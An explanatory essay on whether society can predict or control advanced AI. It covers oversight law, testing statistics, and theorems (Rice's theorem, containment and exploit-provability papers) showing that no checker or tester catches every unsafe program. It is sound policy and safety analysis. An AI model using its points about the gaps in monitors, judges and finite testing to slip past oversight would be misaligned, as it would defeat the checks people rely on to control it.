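# Can society predict or control advanced AI programs? The case that it cannot yet, and the remedies of transparency, verification and bans on risky uses

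## What is the argument, and where does it come from?

The argument that society cannot yet predict or control advanced AI programs is a position in AI governance, the study of how laws, institutions and technical standards should shape the building and use of artificial intelligence. Its premise is that developers can build powerful programs without anyone outside the development team checking them, and its three proposed remedies are disclosure, formal verification and use bans. Disclosure, or transparency, means publishing facts about a program, such as its code, training data, test results and accidents, or filing them with a regulator. Formal verification means proving mathematically, in a form a machine can check, that a program meets a specification, a precise statement of what it must do or never do. A use ban outlaws one application of AI but leaves the underlying technology legal.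 Gary Marcus, a psychologist then at New York University, published an early version of part of the argument in the Wall Street Journal in December 2014.

Set out in order, it runs as follows.

1. People can write and release powerful programs without institutional oversight, meaning a body outside the development team with the power to inspect the work, demand changes or forbid it.
2. Nobody can yet reliably predict or control what those programs will do.
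3. Firms and governments are giving those programs power over markets, vehicles and other systems whose failure hurts people.
4. Society should not leave that kind of power with a program whose behaviour nobody can foresee or contain.
5. So society needs disclosure, research into formal verification, and use bans.

Step 4 is easy to leave unstated, but the conclusion does not follow without it, because facts about programs do not by themselves establish what anyone should do about them.

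### Programs and trained models

For most of the history of computing, people wrote the rules that software followed. To catch stolen cards, for example, a bank's programmer might write a rule that blocks any card used in two countries within an hour. If a customer asks why the bank blocked her card, she can get an answer because an engineer can find that rule. The engineer can also change the rule if it turns out to be bad.

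A trained model does the same job differently. The bank's developers collect millions of past payments, each labeled honest or fraudulent, and start with a formula that has a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training software feeds in a payment, compares the formula's output with the label, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough rounds, the formula sorts new payments well. Nobody wrote a rule about two countries, so if the model behaves as though it had one, that rule is spread across the weights, and there is no single line of code that developers can find and change. Large language models, the trained models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are trained in much the same way, with text in place of payments. The model predicts the next fragment of a sentence, and the software adjusts the weights according to how wrong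 the prediction was.

Hand-written programs can be unpredictable too, because programmers who know every rule can still fail to foresee how the rules combine. Thirty yes-or-no settings give more than a billion possible states, and each further setting doubles the number, so testers cannot check them all. Engineers call this state space explosion. MIRI (2014), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, cited it as one reason why the AI software of the time was already hard to verify, and added that adaptive AI in particular often behaves in ways its makers neither wanted nor expected. Training makes this problem worse, and it also removes the readable program text that engineers used to rely on when they could not test everything.

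### Prediction and control

In this argument, prediction means saying before a program runs what it will do. That can be a forecast of each act or, more modestly, a bound on how often the program will fail, which is much easier to establish. If a program gets through 3,000 independent trials without a failure, a standard statistical rule (divide three by the number of trials) gives about 95 per cent confidence that its true failure rate is below one in 1,000. But that figure holds only for conditions like those of the trials. MIRI raised this problem for artificial general intelligence, a program able to do almost any intellectual task. It argued that users would keep moving such a program into new settings, because it would be useful nearly everywhere, and that neither the tests nor the written requirements would keep up.

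Control means being able to keep a program within set limits, correct it and stop it, whether or not anyone foresaw what it would do. A program can therefore be controlled without being predictable. A chess program's programmers cannot say what it will play on move thirty (if they could, they would play as well as it does), but it can make only legal moves, and its owner can switch it off. The reverse is also possible. A developer that has published a model's weights may know quite accurately how often the model will give dangerous instructions to people who ask, but be unable to stop it because the copies are on other people's computers.

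Step 2 has to establish that society lacks both prediction and control, so a critic who shows that either one is available for a particular use has largely answered it for that use. An unpredictable program may be quite tolerable in a hospital, for example, if a doctor must approve its every suggestion. But control usually depends on some prediction, since whoever sets the limits has to know which acts could do harm. That is trivial in chess, where the program can only make moves on the board, but much harder for a program that can send email and spend money.

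### Which steps are facts, and what would refute them

The claim about oversight is factual. It concerns what people *can* do, so it is true if even one group can build a powerful program with no outside body able to stop it. To refute it, someone would have to show that wherever such programs can practicably be built, a body has the power to inspect and forbid the work, in practice and not only in statute, and that developers cannot evade it. The legal scholar Matthew Scherer has analysed why AI development tends to escape regulators' notice. Whether the claim is true also depends heavily on what "powerful" means. If it covers anything that runs on a laptop, the claim is close to trivially true. If it covers only programs that need a large data centre to train, there are far fewer builders to watch, and the claim could become false within a few years of determined lawmaking.

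Whether anyone can predict or control these programs is also a question of fact, though deciding what counts as "reliably" takes judgement. A failure rate that is acceptable in film recommendations would be intolerable in a car's brakes. It would count against the claim if a developer published, before release, an upper limit on how often its program would do serious harm, and that limit held through years of wide use, including attempts to break the program. It would also count against the claim if a set of controls kept working while skilled testers attacked it. Because the claim includes the word "yet", research could make it false in future without showing that it had ever been wrong.

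The claim that programs hold power over markets and vehicles is the easiest to check, since one can look at what places the orders and what steers the vehicles. But the argument works only if the programs that hold this power are the same ones that nobody can predict. Many trading programs follow hand-written rules, and we can learn little about them from evidence that chatbots behave oddly. Someone who took the evidence of unpredictability from trained models and the evidence of power from ordinary software would be using "program" in two senses. A critic could rebut the claim sector by sector, showing either that a person still makes the decisions that matter or that engineers understand the program in charge well enough.

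Step 4 is a judgement that no experiment will refute. One can still object that the same reasoning would count against giving power to people, which society has always done even though nobody can predict them. No hospital can say in advance what a surgeon will do under pressure, so hospitals rely on training, supervision and the threat of a lawsuit. The usual reply is that long experience has taught everyone roughly how people fail. MIRI argued that artificial agents will differ from human ones and so violate many natural expectations about how something intelligent behaves. The scale also differs, because a careless surgeon is only one person, while a fault in a program is present in every copy. This reply seems strong enough to justify some new kind of check, but it does not settle which kind.

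The conclusion is therefore a judgement that depends on a further factual claim, that the remedies would work. Disclosure is meant to address the lack of outside checking, verification the lack of prediction, and use bans the handing over of power. A critic might accept everything up to this point and still reject the remedies, on the grounds that disclosure reveals little of use, that proofs do not cover the programs people worry about, or that licensing or stricter liability would do better. Unlike the other two remedies, use bans require no progress in understanding the programs, since a legislature can forbid a use precisely because nobody knows how the program will behave in it.

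### Marcus in 2014

Marcus wrote *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t a Threat–Yet* in response to public alarm about AI. The cosmologist Stephen Hawking had suggested that AI might threaten the human species, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk had compared work on it to summoning a demon. According to a summary on the Complex Events website, Marcus granted that they had a point but put that danger many decades away. He thought the more immediate problem was that people were already giving a great deal of power to automated systems, such as those in stock markets and self-driving cars, without being sure that the systems could handle it. His suggestions included funding advances in program verification and passing laws on automated systems in specific, risky applications.

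Marcus's position on prediction is harder to pin down. *Maybe it is time to fear the robots* (Nelson, 2014), a column in an electronics magazine, quoted him as writing that "we have absolutely no way, so far, of predicting or regulating what comes next". This could refer to what a given program will do next, but it reads more naturally as a remark about where the technology is heading. He was more direct in an undated interview with PBS. Asked whether people should fear robots, he answered that nobody yet had a proof that machines would not get out of control, and that investment in technology to prevent harm should start sooner rather than later. He conceded that some of the frightening stories were probably fanciful. His argument was about the burden of proof, since he wanted assurance of safety before trouble came rather than waiting for evidence of danger.

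EconTalk's interview *Gary Marcus on the Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Brain* (15 December 2014) fits the same pattern. According to the programme's description, Marcus proposes higher programming standards to reduce mistakes that would be catastrophic if advanced AI did arrive.

None of these accounts contains a call for transparency or the claim that anyone can write a powerful program without oversight. Marcus called for transparency later, in 2023. The premise about oversight is part of the full argument, and the closest he comes to it in the 2014 accounts is his remark about having no way of "regulating what comes next."

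### Why the argument does not need superintelligence

No step of the argument involves superintelligence, which usually means a machine that far exceeds human ability at nearly everything. To do damage, a program needs a position of power and a fault, and a simple program can have both. Nelson reports that Marcus's own example was a stock-market flash crash, a sudden collapse in prices.

Marcus's expectations of what machines would soon do have aged badly in at least one respect. He told PBS that robots as capable as people at almost anything might take 50 or 100 years. In *Machines Won't Be Thinking Anytime Soon*, Marcus (2015) saw no barrier in principle to machine thought but pointed out that no open-ended AI system could write an essay good enough to pass a freshman composition class. He didn't expect faster computers or more data to close the gap, and bet instead on understanding the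 assumptions about the world that evolution has built into human minds. ChatGPT appeared less than eight years later, in November 2022, and the host of GZERO Media's *Getting to know generative AI with Gary Marcus* introduced it as a tool that writes college term papers. It came largely from more computation, more text and better learning algorithms, the routes Marcus had bet against.

Marcus did not take fluent prose as a refutation. In Undark's *Why Mastering Language Is So Difficult for AI* (2022), he called GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, "an interesting experiment" but remained critical of it. He had already complained, in *Is Big Data Taking Us Closer to the Deeper Questions*, that machine translation was not good enough to trust, and that nobody would rely on it for a legal document. Step 2 of the argument is about this kind of trust, which a program can fail to earn even if it passes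 the essay test.

The argument still holds even though the example failed, and in one way it is stronger, because people hand more work to programs that can do more. But the failure does cast doubt on the timetable. If capable machines were half a century away, researchers would have decades to work on verification. If they may arrive sooner, disclosure rules and bans on risky uses look better by comparison, because a legislature can pass them in a year or two.

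Marcus's emphasis shifted towards institutions. He testified on 16 May 2023 at the hearing recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023), and told PBS afterwards that nobody really knew the scope of the risks. In his written answers that June, *Replies to Senate Queries* (Marcus, 2023), he described current systems as opaque and hard to predict with precision. He asked for mandatory transparency about how they work and what data went into them, a national AI agency, audits after release, and an approval process for large-scale deployment. Under that process, modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration's, companies would have to make a safety case to outside experts. The answers do not mention program verification, and the research money he wanted was for AI that could reason about human values. An approval process would also go further than the three remedies,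 because it would create the missing oversight directly, whereas disclosure and use bans leave a developer free to release first and answer questions afterwards.

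## Can anyone still build a powerful AI program without oversight?

In 2016, American law let people build powerful AI programs with almost no outside check. A few states had rules for self-driving cars and drones, but hardly any other statute dealt with AI as such. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, the lawyer Matthew Scherer (2016) explained why regulators would find that gap hard to fill. He thought some of the worst problems came from how people build AI rather than from what the finished program does.

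### Four features that make checking hard

Scherer described AI development as discreet, diffuse, discrete and opaque. Discreet work needs little visible infrastructure, and he noted that someone could contribute to an AI project from a garage, a dorm room or the lobby of a train station. Diffuse work is done by people in different places. On one day in April 2015, nine people in at least four countries made nineteen changes to scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning code, and some of them gave no location. Discrete work comes in separate pieces, made at different times by people who never coordinated, so the author of a component may not know which programs will use it. The result is opaque if the makers keep their code secret and outsiders cannot reconstruct it from the product.

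The dangerous technologies of the twentieth century were easier to police than AI. A nuclear plant or chemical works was hard to hide, needed staff on site, and cost so much that only governments and large companies could build one. Regulators therefore knew who was responsible and where to send inspectors. Scherer feared that with AI they might know neither, and that a firm that disliked its country's rules could move the work abroad at little cost.

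He did not think this made regulation hopeless. Courts already divide blame among the makers of a car's parts, and a legislature could make AI less opaque by requiring firms to publish their code. He also pointed out that although AI could be developed secretly in scattered garages, it need not be. Large companies were already buying AI firms (Google had paid $500 million for the British firm DeepMind in January 2014), and he expected their size to matter most if computing power turned out to be crucial.

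### Training a frontier model

Computing power turned out to be crucial. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The main federal bill on the subject defines it by the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, with a threshold of 10²⁶ (a one followed by 26 zeros).

Renting the chips for a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost roughly $140 million. Nvidia's H100, a standard data-centre chip of 2023 and 2024, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on paper, and developers get perhaps 40 per cent of that in training. At that rate the run takes about 70 million chip-hours, or 32,000 chips running for three months. The estimate assumes that a chip rents for $2 an hour, and it excludes salaries, data and failed attempts. Newer chips lower the cost, but a hobbyist still could not afford it.

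Frontier AI development looks much more like Scherer's nuclear plants than his dorm rooms, because the developers are few and well known, and they need buildings full of expensive equipment. But the models are still opaque. An inspector can look at the tanks and valves in a chemical works and judge what might go wrong, but can't tell from the racks of chips in a data centre what the model running on them will do.

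### Who can inspect or forbid

A regulator that can find a developer does not necessarily have power over it. On paper the European Commission has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which include those behind chatbots. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through experts, order the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. But developers do not need the Commission's approval before release, and the Commission has little power over a company that keeps its model out of the EU.

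No American statute requires a developer to get approval before training or releasing a frontier model. The federal government has relied on promises. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the president ordered a voluntary scheme in June 2026 under which officials can examine frontier models before release. On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page in which they agreed to four layers of checks:

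- internal controls during training and deployment, including controls to stop models hacking into other systems;
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work;
- an outside auditor;
- a committee of the board that reviews the audits and sees that the company fixes what they find.

Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though President Trump called it "morally binding". CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed on 3 December to hire the auditor by the end of the month, and said they aimed to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

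None of this quite amounts to institutional oversight, because a company that invites an auditor in can limit what the auditor sees or end the arrangement. The promises may still have some legal weight, since a company that breaks a public commitment may be deceiving its customers, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, polices deception. The FTC is already investigating several AI companies after a series of breaches by autonomous agents, and the law firm Baker Botts expects it to compel executives to testify and hand over documents. This power lets the FTC inspect companies, but the agency is using it only after the breaches have happened.

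States have gone further. California's disclosure law for frontier developers is already in force, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. An Illinois Act signed in July 2026 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, according to the National Law Review. The auditor's report goes to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, and the public gets a redacted version. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

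The Illinois auditor mainly checks whether a developer has followed its own safety framework. The developer writes the framework on topics that the Act prescribes, and the state can penalise it for departing from what it wrote. A developer with a lax framework could therefore pass by following it. Illinois will also forbid large developers to operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, but the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. That is less than a tenth of one per cent of revenue for the smallest company it applies to.

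California has instead started by regulating auditors. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*, by Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that testified for the bills, describes two California laws. SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups to set standards for independent verification organisations. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from selling AI audits. As described there, the laws set rules for auditors but do not yet require audits. Virginia is at an earlier stage, with a commission studying how the state might license auditors.

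The bill that would change the most is H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte, Democrat Lori Trahan and other members of Congress introduced in July 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes a new Commerce Department official who would license independent verifiers. Each of the largest developers would have to hire one and give it access to unredacted records at any time. The verifier would judge whether the developer's precautions are good enough, not just whether the developer followed them. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional suspension would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary renewed it on fresh findings. Breaking an order could cost $10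 million a day.

This is finally a power to forbid, and it covers models that a company has never released. But its standard is hard to apply. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines adequate precautions as those that leave a model's expected benefits greater than its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. A verifier must therefore estimate how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe, and if the second step of the argument is right, nobody can yet do that reliably. The verifier could still catch developers whose precautions were obviously poor, and that may be most of its value.

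The bill would also override state laws on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports, including Illinois's audit requirement. It has made little progress. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its introduction and referral to two House committees on 23 July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and possibly a December floor vote on a combined package. In late November, a summary of a post by the lawyer Jonathan Tam still listed the federal proposals as not yet law.

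Developers can still train frontier AI models without oversight if they stay in the United States, where regulators could easily find them but lack the legal authority to stop them. This is largely no longer true of developers that sell in Europe, although they can release a model first and face questions later.

### Running or altering an open-weight model

The developer of an open-weight model has published its weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and change it. The cost of training then matters much less, because somebody else has already paid it. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte of memory, which is too much for a laptop but fits on a single large rented server.

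How powerful a model people can run without oversight depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, estimated in October 2025 that the lag was about three months on average. That December, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave a range of four to eight months. Both figures describe the models of 2025, and the gap shifts with each major release. They also rest mostly on standard tests, and some models may do better on those tests than in ordinary use. But even if the true lag were a year, overseeing only closed models would just delay when people could run equally capable ones without oversight.

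All four of Scherer's features apply here. Someone who downloads a model can work in private, combine it with other people's components and pass on the result anonymously. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell told a Senate subcommittee in 2023 that the spread of open-source language models was a reason to regulate quickly, because it would make enforcement harder and harder (*Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*).

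A regulator could step in at one point, when a large developer publishes a model's weights, because both the company and the release are visible. H.R. 9925 would count a release of weights as a substantial modification if it calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, and a developer would have to publish its risk assessments when it made such a modification. Once the weights are published, no order can recall the copies. People who run and alter these models can plainly do so without oversight, and a legislature could impose oversight only on the few organisations that train them, some of which are in other countries.

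### Building an agent on a rented model

An agent is a trained model that uses tools, such as email or a payment account, to carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. The easiest way to build one is to rent the model from a developer such as OpenAI. A programmer can open an account, write instructions, connect the tools and pay for each use without any official's approval.

The programmer still depends on the model's owner, which sets terms of use, can see the requests that reach its servers, and can close the account. The owner is literally a body outside the agent's development team with the power to forbid. But it is also a company selling to a customer, and it sees only part of what the agent does. If an agent sends the model a request to draft a payment instruction, the owner may not know whether the agent is running a simulation or has access to a real bank account.

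Regulators may eventually oversee businesses that rent AI models through the companies that own those models. If a model's owner has legal duties, it can pass some of them on to thousands of customers, more than any agency could visit. Tam says businesses that use frontier models should check their contracts with AI developers for safety and reporting duties, restrict what their systems can do, and have a way to suspend autonomous functions. For now, anyone can still build a powerful agent on a rented model without oversight, though the company that owns the model can cut off access. Builders can avoid that control by switching to an open-weight model.

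### A small firm and its agent

Suppose a twelve-person firm with $4 million in annual revenue fine-tunes a strong open-weight model (trains it a little further on examples of a particular job) to read a client's invoices and pay its suppliers. The firm sells the finished agent to a few hundred businesses.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per weight in use per fragment of text. If the original model uses 40 billion weights at a time and its developer trained it on 20 trillion fragments, the total is 6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹³), or 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about half of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a twentieth of the American bill's threshold. Fine-tuning on 500 million fragments adds 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, or 1/40,000 of that total, and would cost perhaps a few hundred dollars in rented computing.

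The table compares the firm with the main thresholds. The Illinois figures come from the National Law Review, and the federal bill's figures come from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The EU row relies on Commission guidelines, under which a firm that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

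| Rule | Who has duties | Main duties | Does it reach the firm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers, and modifiers who use over a third of the original computation | Documentation; risk assessment above 10²⁵ operations | No |
| Illinois, audits from 2028 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Safety framework, yearly audit | No |
| White House Accord | Six signatories | Voluntary controls and audit | No |
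| H.R. 9925, lowest tier | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Transparency report, incident reports | No, with this model |
| H.R. 9925, large | As above, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Safety framework, yearly audit, registration | No |
| H.R. 9925, very large | As above, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Licensed verifier | No |

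The firm would escape all of them, and no public body checks the invoice agent before it starts moving money. Other law still applies, so a client who loses money can sue, and the FTC can act if the firm lies about its product. If the firm sold an agent for hiring instead, the AI Act's separate rules on high-risk uses would also matter once they apply.

The answer is less clear if the original model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. H.R. 9925 counts the original training run as well as later fine-tuning, so the firm's altered copy would still be a frontier model. The firm would be a frontier developer if a few hundred dollars of fine-tuning means that it "has trained" a frontier model, and the wording could support either reading. If it is one, its twelve people would have to publish a transparency report and report any critical safety incident, with fines of up to $1 million a day,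 which seems harsh. If it is not, it again has no duties under the bill, which leaves a large gap. The Commerce Department would have to write rules on when a modification is substantial, and those rules might settle the matter.

A fixed computation threshold will also gradually miss models as capable as those it once covered, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability with less computation. Under the bill, officials must consider such advances when they review the threshold, but they can only raise it. Congress would have to pass another law to lower it.

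### Licences and certificates

Several people have proposed closing these gaps with a general regulator. Marcus's proposed national agency would require FDA-style approval before large-scale deployment. Russell similarly wanted governments to license providers and to register hardware, software systems and possibly large training runs. Providers would have to show that a system met basic safety criteria before they deployed it, and if they could not, he wrote, "so be it". They would also need a working way to shut down a system and every copy of it. That would be very hard for a model with published weights, so in practice the requirement might prohibit publishing them.

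Scherer preferred to make firms more liable for harm if they skipped the safety check. Under his proposed Artificial Intelligence Development Act, a new agency would certify AI systems as safe, but firms could still sell uncertified ones. To get a certificate, a firm would give the agency its complete source code and test results, and the agency would then run its own tests. A person harmed by a certified system would have to prove negligence, meaning that someone had failed to take reasonable care. A person harmed by an uncertified system would only have to show that it caused the harm (strict liability), and could recover the full sum from any company that developed, sold or operated it (joint and several liability). The agency would also keep a fund to compensate victims of certified systems whose makers had gone bankrupt.

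The scheme handles the small firm better than a computation threshold does. Even if the original model had a certificate, the firm's fine-tuning would probably take it outside the certified design. Scherer would have the court determine when the product departed from that design and hold those responsible for later changes strictly liable. The firm would then have a reason to seek its own certificate, or at least to think hard before connecting its agent to bank accounts. But a firm with $4 million in revenue cannot pay for a $100 million loss, however strict its liability, and Scherer's compensation fund would not help because it covers only certified systems. Compulsory insurance, one of the alternatives he mentioned, might address this, since an insurer would have to look at the agent before covering it.

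The choice between licences and liability seems to depend mostly on how bad the worst accidents could be. Liability works when a court can make someone pay for the harm afterwards, which is plausible for misdirected payments. It works much less well for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer and leave nobody to compensate. Scherer accepted this and wrote that if AI posed a catastrophic risk, something as strict as drug approval might be necessary.

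### Objections to a gatekeeper

Critics worry that large firms would capture the system and use it to keep competitors out. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for a regulatory "moat". Amuse on X's newsletter essay *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* makes the point about H.R. 9925. If only a few organisations qualify as verifiers and each has a long queue, a new laboratory could run out of money while it waits. OpenAI's support for the bill's audits, reported in CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, is weak evidence for this worry, since a company that sincerely wanted audits would support them too.

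The best reply on H.R. 9925 is that newcomers would not need a licensed verifier. The newsletter acknowledges that the requirement begins only after a company has spent $10 billion on development and taken in $5 billion in revenue. The bill would also require Congress's auditors to report every year on the market for verifiers and the verifiers' independence from the industry.

Verifiers seem more likely to be captured through their need to keep clients. The bill would bar them from having financial ties to the AI industry, but developers would still choose their own verifiers, and there are so few top-tier developers that losing one as a client could ruin a verifier. The Transparency Coalition compares AI auditors to accounting firms, and argues from the example of Arthur Andersen, which collapsed because it had approved Enron's accounts, that auditors have strong reasons to be honest. The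 same example could equally show that those reasons are sometimes not enough. Representative Josh Gottheimer would rather have the government review the most advanced models itself, which would remove the commercial pressure but introduce political pressure.

Russell answered the objection about the burden on small firms by comparing AI with restaurants. A restaurant needs about ten permits to open in the United States, yet some 50,000 new ones open every year. Scott Franklin, a sponsor of H.R. 9925, said in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that the bill applies only to a "handful of companies". This spares small firms the burden but also leaves the invoice agent unchecked. A legislature that wants to oversee what small firms build will have to accept some version of Russell's permits.

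Others object that nobody can regulate AI without first defining it. Scherer took this seriously, because the leading textbook offered eight definitions and the popular definition, a machine that pursues goals, might include a simple stamping press. He settled for defining AI as machines that do tasks that would need intelligence in a human, and admitted that this was circular. But laws often rely on imprecise terms, and he proposed that the agency write a definition, revise it regularly and submit each version to the legislature. Recent laws mostly avoid the problem by using numbers of operations and dollars, which make it fairly clear who has to comply but don't measure danger.

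It may also be better to rely on existing regulators. Road safety agencies know about cars and financial regulators know about markets, so each could deal with AI in its own field. Russell replied that a new agency would bring scarce expertise into government and could write rules faster than Congress passes bills. He pointed out that the EU had to add a whole section on language models to its AI Act because the drafters didn't have them in mind when they began. A general-purpose model also doesn't belong to a single field, since it may both write software and give medical advice.

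The frontier laws do not cover specialised programs. H.R. 9925 applies only to models that learn from broad data and adapt to a wide range of tasks, so it would not cover a program built solely to trade shares, however much computation was used to train it. Sector regulators still mainly oversee the markets and vehicles that worried Marcus in 2014, and the kind of AI agency now proposed in Congress would not change that.

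## Why is it hard to predict or control what an AI program will do?

Step 2 of the argument is that nobody can yet reliably predict or control powerful programs. Mathematicians have proved that no general method can answer certain questions about programs. Engineers have found that testing, the usual substitute for proof, reveals little about rare failures and can mislead about common ones. The engineering evidence supports the claim much better than the more dramatic mathematical results do.

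### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually finish or run forever. This is often easy for a particular program, such as one that prints one word and stops. But no single method gives the right answer for every program and input, as Alan Turing proved in a slightly different form in 1936.

The usual proof assumes that a checker can always correctly predict whether a program will halt, and derives a contradiction. A programmer could use this checker to write a program that runs it on the program's own text and then does the opposite of what it predicts. If the checker predicts that the program will halt, the program loops forever, and if it predicts that the program will run forever, the program halts. The checker is wrong about this program, so a checker that is never wrong cannot exist.

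Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, extends this result to almost every question about behaviour. If a property depends only on what a program does, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no method can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. "Never pays the wrong supplier" and "never harms anyone" are both properties of this kind.

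*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies the result to harm. Suppose a harm checker could always correctly determine whether running any given program would hurt people. To find out whether a program T halts, someone could write a new program that first runs T in isolation and then does something harmful. The harmful part runs only if T halts, so checking the new program for harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The paper then argues that a superintelligent machine could run any program, so no algorithm could contain it in every situation. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) sets up the same problem for a "universal alignment verifier", an algorithm that would sort all programs into safe and unsafe. By its standard, a program is unsafe if it commits a single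 violation on a single input.

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, also cites Rice's theorem but offers a separate proof of his own. If a person could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence, she could make the same decisions herself. She would then be as intelligent as the machine, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. At most, this proof shows that an unaided person cannot predict every act exactly. She can still rule some acts out. If she knows that the machine has no connection to a bank, for example, she can predict that it will make no payments, however clever it is. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical prediction can do better than chance.

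### What the theorems leave open

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge answered Alfonseca and colleagues within weeks. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers study particular ones. Mathematicians can likewise prove particular statements, such as Pythagoras' theorem, even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

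One of Alfonseca and colleagues' own examples now illustrates the reply. A busy beaver is a very simple machine that halts after writing the most symbols possible for its number of internal states. No general method can identify busy beavers, and in 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues noted that about 40 machines with five states were still unsettled. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled all the five-state machines, using special arguments for the difficult cases, and checked the proof by computer. The six-state case is still open, and whether one of its machines halts depends on an unsolved problem in number theory. So even a tiny program can be very hard to analyse.

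In 2021, CSER also argued that developers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. That argument is weaker now, because coding agents routinely write and run new programs, and this is a large part of what their customers pay for. If a program will run any code it receives, the problem is undecidable again, because no method can determine for every piece of code whether running it would do harm. But developers can still predict a good deal by limiting what the code can reach. If the computer that runs the code has no network connection, they can be confident that the code will not send email, even if they know nothing else about it.

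Real computers also have finite memory, so in principle one could work out everything they might do. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) make this point about ordinary neural networks in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. These networks do a fixed amount of arithmetic for each output and always finish, so someone could run one on every possible input and check the results. An input of L bits can take 2^L values. A prompt of 1,000 characters, at eight bits each, is 8,000 bits long, so there are more than 10^2,400 possible prompts. The problem is therefore decidable, but nobody will ever check every prompt because it would take too much computation.

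An agent runs the network in a loop, so the whole system is no longer guaranteed to finish unless its makers cap the number of steps. Melo and colleagues also suggest a filter: a judge program inspects each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default, so every final output passes the judge. They admit that the hard part is then writing the judge. With an agent, a series of acceptable outputs can also add up to an unacceptable result.

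The theorems do explain why attacking a program is easier than showing that it is safe. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, define an exploit as a program that makes a system do something it must never do. One working example is enough to show that a system has an exploit, but showing that it has none requires a proof that covers every possible attack. No list of failed attacks can replace that proof, because an untried attack might still work.

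Even a very good AI tester cannot guarantee that a program is safe by trying a limited number of attacks on it. Suppose the tester declares a program safe whenever all its attacks fail. Any exploit it reports is real, because it has already run the attack successfully. But Kang and Kim prove that, however well it chooses its attacks, it will pass infinitely many unsafe programs as safe. A better tester is still well worth having, because it finds more vulnerabilities for the same effort.

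This means that no regulator will ever have a scanner that returns the right verdict on every program. A regulator could instead use a scanner that sometimes returns "don't know", and withhold approval from any program that gets that result. Or it could require developers to write their programs in a form that makes proof possible, as engineers already do for some programs.

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and concludes that completely safe AI is unattainable. He accepts that a program that plays noughts and crosses is fully controllable, but he focuses on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He also objects that nobody has shown that the control problem can be solved, even in principle. That is a fair point about the burden of proof, but the lack of such a proof does not show that the problem is unsolvable. Nobody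 has produced a proof of safety for existing models either, so developers rely on tests.

### What a thousand clean tests show

By the divide-by-three rule described earlier, a developer that runs 1,000 independent tests without a failure can say with 95 per cent confidence that the program fails less than 0.3 per cent of the time. (The rule comes from setting (1 − p)^1,000, the chance of no failures when the true failure rate is p, equal to 5 per cent.) A program within that limit could still fail up to about 3,000 times in a million uses.

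Halving the upper bound on a program's failure rate takes twice as many tests. To show that a program fails less than once in a million uses, the developer needs about three million tests without a failure, and more if one fails. That may be feasible for a chatbot if another program can mark the answers, but it is much less feasible if each test takes an agent a day and an expert has to read the result.

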